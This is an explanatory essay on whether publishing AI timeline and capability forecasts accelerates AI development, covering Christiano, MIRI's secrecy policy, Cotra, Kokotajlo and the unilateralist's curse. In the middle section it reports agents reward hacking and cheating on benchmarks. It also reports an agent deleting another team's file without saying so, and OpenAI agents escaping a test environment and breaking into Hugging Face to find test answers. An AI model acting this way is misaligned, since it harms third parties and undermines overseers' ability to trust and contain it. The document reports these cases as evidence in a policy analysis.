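Christiano also made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. This estimate can't come from the same calculation, because if the give-back were exactly 0.5 and later days were worth exactly twice as much, acceleration would do no net harm and there would be nothing to compare the benefits with. He must have counted some acceleration as harmful, and a footnote confirms that he thought further acceleration in 2023 was bad in expectation.

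He believed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent. If the figure was 20 percent, then by his ratio acceleration would add back only 2 to 4 percent. Developers who underestimate their own systems may spend too little on security, or assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments are also more likely to act if they have clear evidence of dangerous abilities.

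In weighing the risk, Christiano thought that the people pushing AI forward already understood what language models could do, so published tests would mostly inform everyone else. Enthusiasts were already working hard enough to run short of chips and trained researchers, and each new enthusiast would add less than the one before. Many of the ideas that a paper might give away were also easy to find. For example, the trick of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers had appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

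These are good reasons to think publishing does less harm than it appears to, but none of them supports a factor of five over a factor of two or 20. Christiano was also estimating the effects of publishing what current systems can do, whereas much of timelines research explains why they improve, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. A reader of his post similarly concluded that it was fine to share test results but bad to share techniques for training the underlying models. By that standard, METR's time horizon is fairly safe to publish, and a study showing which training methods account for most of the recent progress is much less safe.

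### What has changed since 2023

Christiano was especially relaxed about speeding up agents because he thought they were an unusually safe kind of AI. People would build them from parts they could understand, and the language model would check each step against what a person would find acceptable. He thought agents might become as useful as human workers before serious reward hacking appeared, where a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

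This has proved only partly right. Todd lists four main drivers of recent progress, and two of them fit Christiano's picture, namely giving models more time to reason and surrounding them with software that organises their work into steps. A third is reinforcement learning. A developer who uses it to train an agent on whole tasks rewards whatever produces a good score, including methods that no person would have approved step by step. This is much closer to the kind of training that Christiano hoped agents would make less necessary.

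Serious reward hacking now occurs too. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
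| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one failure in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes a worse case outside the benchmark. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

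Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that 37.1 percent of their passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33 percent to 8.5 percent. So a model may still take a step when its instructions make clear that people would object to it.

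In Christiano's defence, today's agents can often do work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so they did become very useful before the break-in at Hugging Face. The models with the lowest cheating rates are also among the strongest, which suggests developers can make agents more capable without making them cheat more. But he was too optimistic about how safe agents would be, and his case for being relaxed about speeding them up is now weaker.

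His wider argument doesn't depend on agents being safer than other AI. He said he would be ambivalent about acceleration even if they weren't, and he didn't count their safety as a benefit in his guess of five to ten times. The bigger problem is that his calculation was based on conditions in 2023. He expected to get time back because developers had spent so little on agents, but they have since spent a great deal. A later day was worth more because the most dangerous systems were still some way off. If those systems are now only a year or two away, there is less time left to get any back, and a day now is already one of the valuable days. If speeding up AI by one day gives back 0.2 days later, and later days are worth 1.5 times as much, it loses 0.7 days of useful time overall.

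The feedback loop could make this worse. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. If each improvement helps researchers make the next one, progress made a day early may also bring later progress forward, rather than leaving less to be made later. Christiano knew of this argument in 2023 but thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it.

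The benefits may have grown as well. When METR published its findings from inside Anthropic, several influential people called for a slowdown, and it's harder to find anyone who sped up because of them. This fits Christiano's prediction that information about capabilities would affect policy more than it affected investment. The benefits and the risk have therefore probably both grown since 2023, and nobody has published a new estimate of the ratio between them.

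### From silence to openness at MIRI

Some people have acted on the opposite view. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote the complaint that began the 2021 debate about publishing timelines. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes a sudden shift towards short timelines in early 2017, after a prominent researcher had told people to expect human-level AI in five to 15 years. MIRI became very secretive and told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. Taylor disagreed with the prevailing view about when AGI would arrive, but people discouraged her from publishing her own estimate because they feared it would bring AI closer.

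Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time of the debate, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him in some of the conversations she described. His two examples were about other matters.

If Taylor's account is right, the people around her suppressed a forecast that disagreed with their own. They were making decisions based on the date they expected, and one of the people best placed to criticise it was afraid to do so in public. An estimate that AGI was further away than they thought would also have been unlikely to make investors hurry. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

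A year after she left, MIRI made secrecy a formal policy for most of its technical research. Soares explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety. The policy covered research on making AI safe rather than forecasts, but the same reasoning would apply to both.

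Soares gave interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of possible errors, as an example of a discovery that is safe to publish, because it makes programs more reliable but no faster. His contrasting example was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning even though it doesn't show anyone how to build an image classifier. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. Soares added that if existing methods were already close to AGI, MIRI's results would matter less to developers, but he didn't want to rely on a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

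He also thought secrecy would help the researchers themselves. They had been avoiding whole areas of thought for fear of where an idea might lead, and they said they could think more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. MIRI expected secrecy to reduce feedback from outsiders and make it harder to raise money and recruit people. It considered these drawbacks substantial but still expected its research to go faster overall.

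Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the policy would at least produce evidence about what happens when a research group keeps its work private. By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the research push behind the policy had "largely failed", but outsiders can't tell why because they never saw most of the work. Secrecy may have contributed by cutting the researchers off from useful criticism, or the problem may have been too hard.

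MIRI changed direction in its 2024 strategy update, putting policy and public communication ahead of research and calling candour a good default. The update also reported a poll in which most of MIRI's researchers gave their own timelines, with a median of nine years until AGI. Seven years earlier, people around MIRI had discouraged Taylor from publishing an estimate.

### Cotra's request

Forecasters sometimes limit the spread of their work for reasons other than the risk of speeding up AI. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted a draft of her report on timelines in an online folder and asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting the main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. The reasons she gave were that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions were not yet the official view of Open Philanthropy, where she worked. Many of the numbers were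 still changing.

Anyone could still read and criticise the whole report, and people were less likely to come across a graph without its explanation. The request did little to keep the details from a developer who wanted them. It may have done more to limit investment and rivalry, because an investor or a minister is more likely to see a graph on social media than to read a long draft.

### Will rivals race anyway?

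Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress towards AGI would make rivals go faster. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He now expected that "rivals will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He thought China would probably find out what American companies were doing, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, so secrecy would mainly keep information from the public and independent scientists.

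He feared that a company would train AGI in secret and leave a few dozen people to decide whether it was safe. If the company published its results and its safety arguments, and gave thousands of outside researchers access, he thought 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower could go into checking them. He didn't want companies to release the model weights.

One reader objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so detailed announcements might show competitors which research direction was working and help them raise money. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is going on already. If so, credible publications mostly help everybody else, who can otherwise dismiss the claims as hype.

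Recent events suggest that Kokotajlo's claim was too strong. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that leaders and researchers at AI companies increasingly felt unable to slow down safely on their own, and were asking governments and rivals to impose limits on everyone. That supports his view that companies were racing hard. But two months later Anthropic postponed a training run for at least six weeks. If a company can choose to slow down, it wasn't bound to race as hard as possible regardless of what it knew, and news about a rival could also make it speed up. Kokotajlo's argument is probably stronger for forecasts than for the announcements he had in mind, because the leading companies learn much less about each other from forecasts.

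### What to do with a risky finding

A forecaster who thinks a finding could speed up AI has several choices besides publishing all of it or none of it.

| Choice | What it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Errors that outside readers would catch | Developers, investors and governments can all use the finding |
| Leave out the method | Developers learning what to build | Readers can't check the forecast, and a date alone can still increase spending and rivalry |
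| Delay | Acceleration while the finding is still new | People plan with older estimates, and another group may publish first |
| Share privately | Wide attention | The forecaster chooses the critics, and the finding may leak |
| Abandon the project | Any harm from this group's work | Nobody benefits, and somebody less careful may do the same work |

Delaying publication is most attractive when other people are bound to make the same discovery. A forecaster can then wait until somebody else publishes and discuss the subject freely afterwards, which avoids speeding up AI development. But if the finding is that AGI is two years away, people who needed the warning may lose much of the time they had to act on it.

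Leaving out the method or sharing it privately makes mistakes harder to find. The AI Futures Project put its December 2025 model online with controls that let anyone change the assumptions. One reader noticed that a small change to a setting about coding also increased the predicted time between automated coding and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, which seemed wrong. The forecasters ran tests and found that the likely reason was that coding would be automated later, when compute would be growing more slowly. This wasn't a mistake in the model, but the reader couldn't have asked about it if the forecasters had published only a date.

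Choosing well is harder when several groups have the same finding. Suppose ten groups have independently discovered something that would do harm if anyone published it, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Each group is right nine times out of ten, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If the groups instead voted and published only when at least six agreed, the chance of a harmful publication would be less than 1 in 6,000. Real groups read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would still reduce the risk, but by less.

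Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking a useful finding is harmful, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them blocks it. Epoch's policy avoids both extremes among its own staff, because one person's objection leads to a discussion rather than a ban, but the policy doesn't stop another institute from publishing the same result.

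Christiano agreed that small groups shouldn't act against a consensus about risk. But he believed most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing information about capabilities, and said he would become more doubtful if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it. He didn't cite a survey. A survey's result could also depend on who was included, since some forecasters want AI to arrive sooner and would support publishing a finding because it would speed up AI development.
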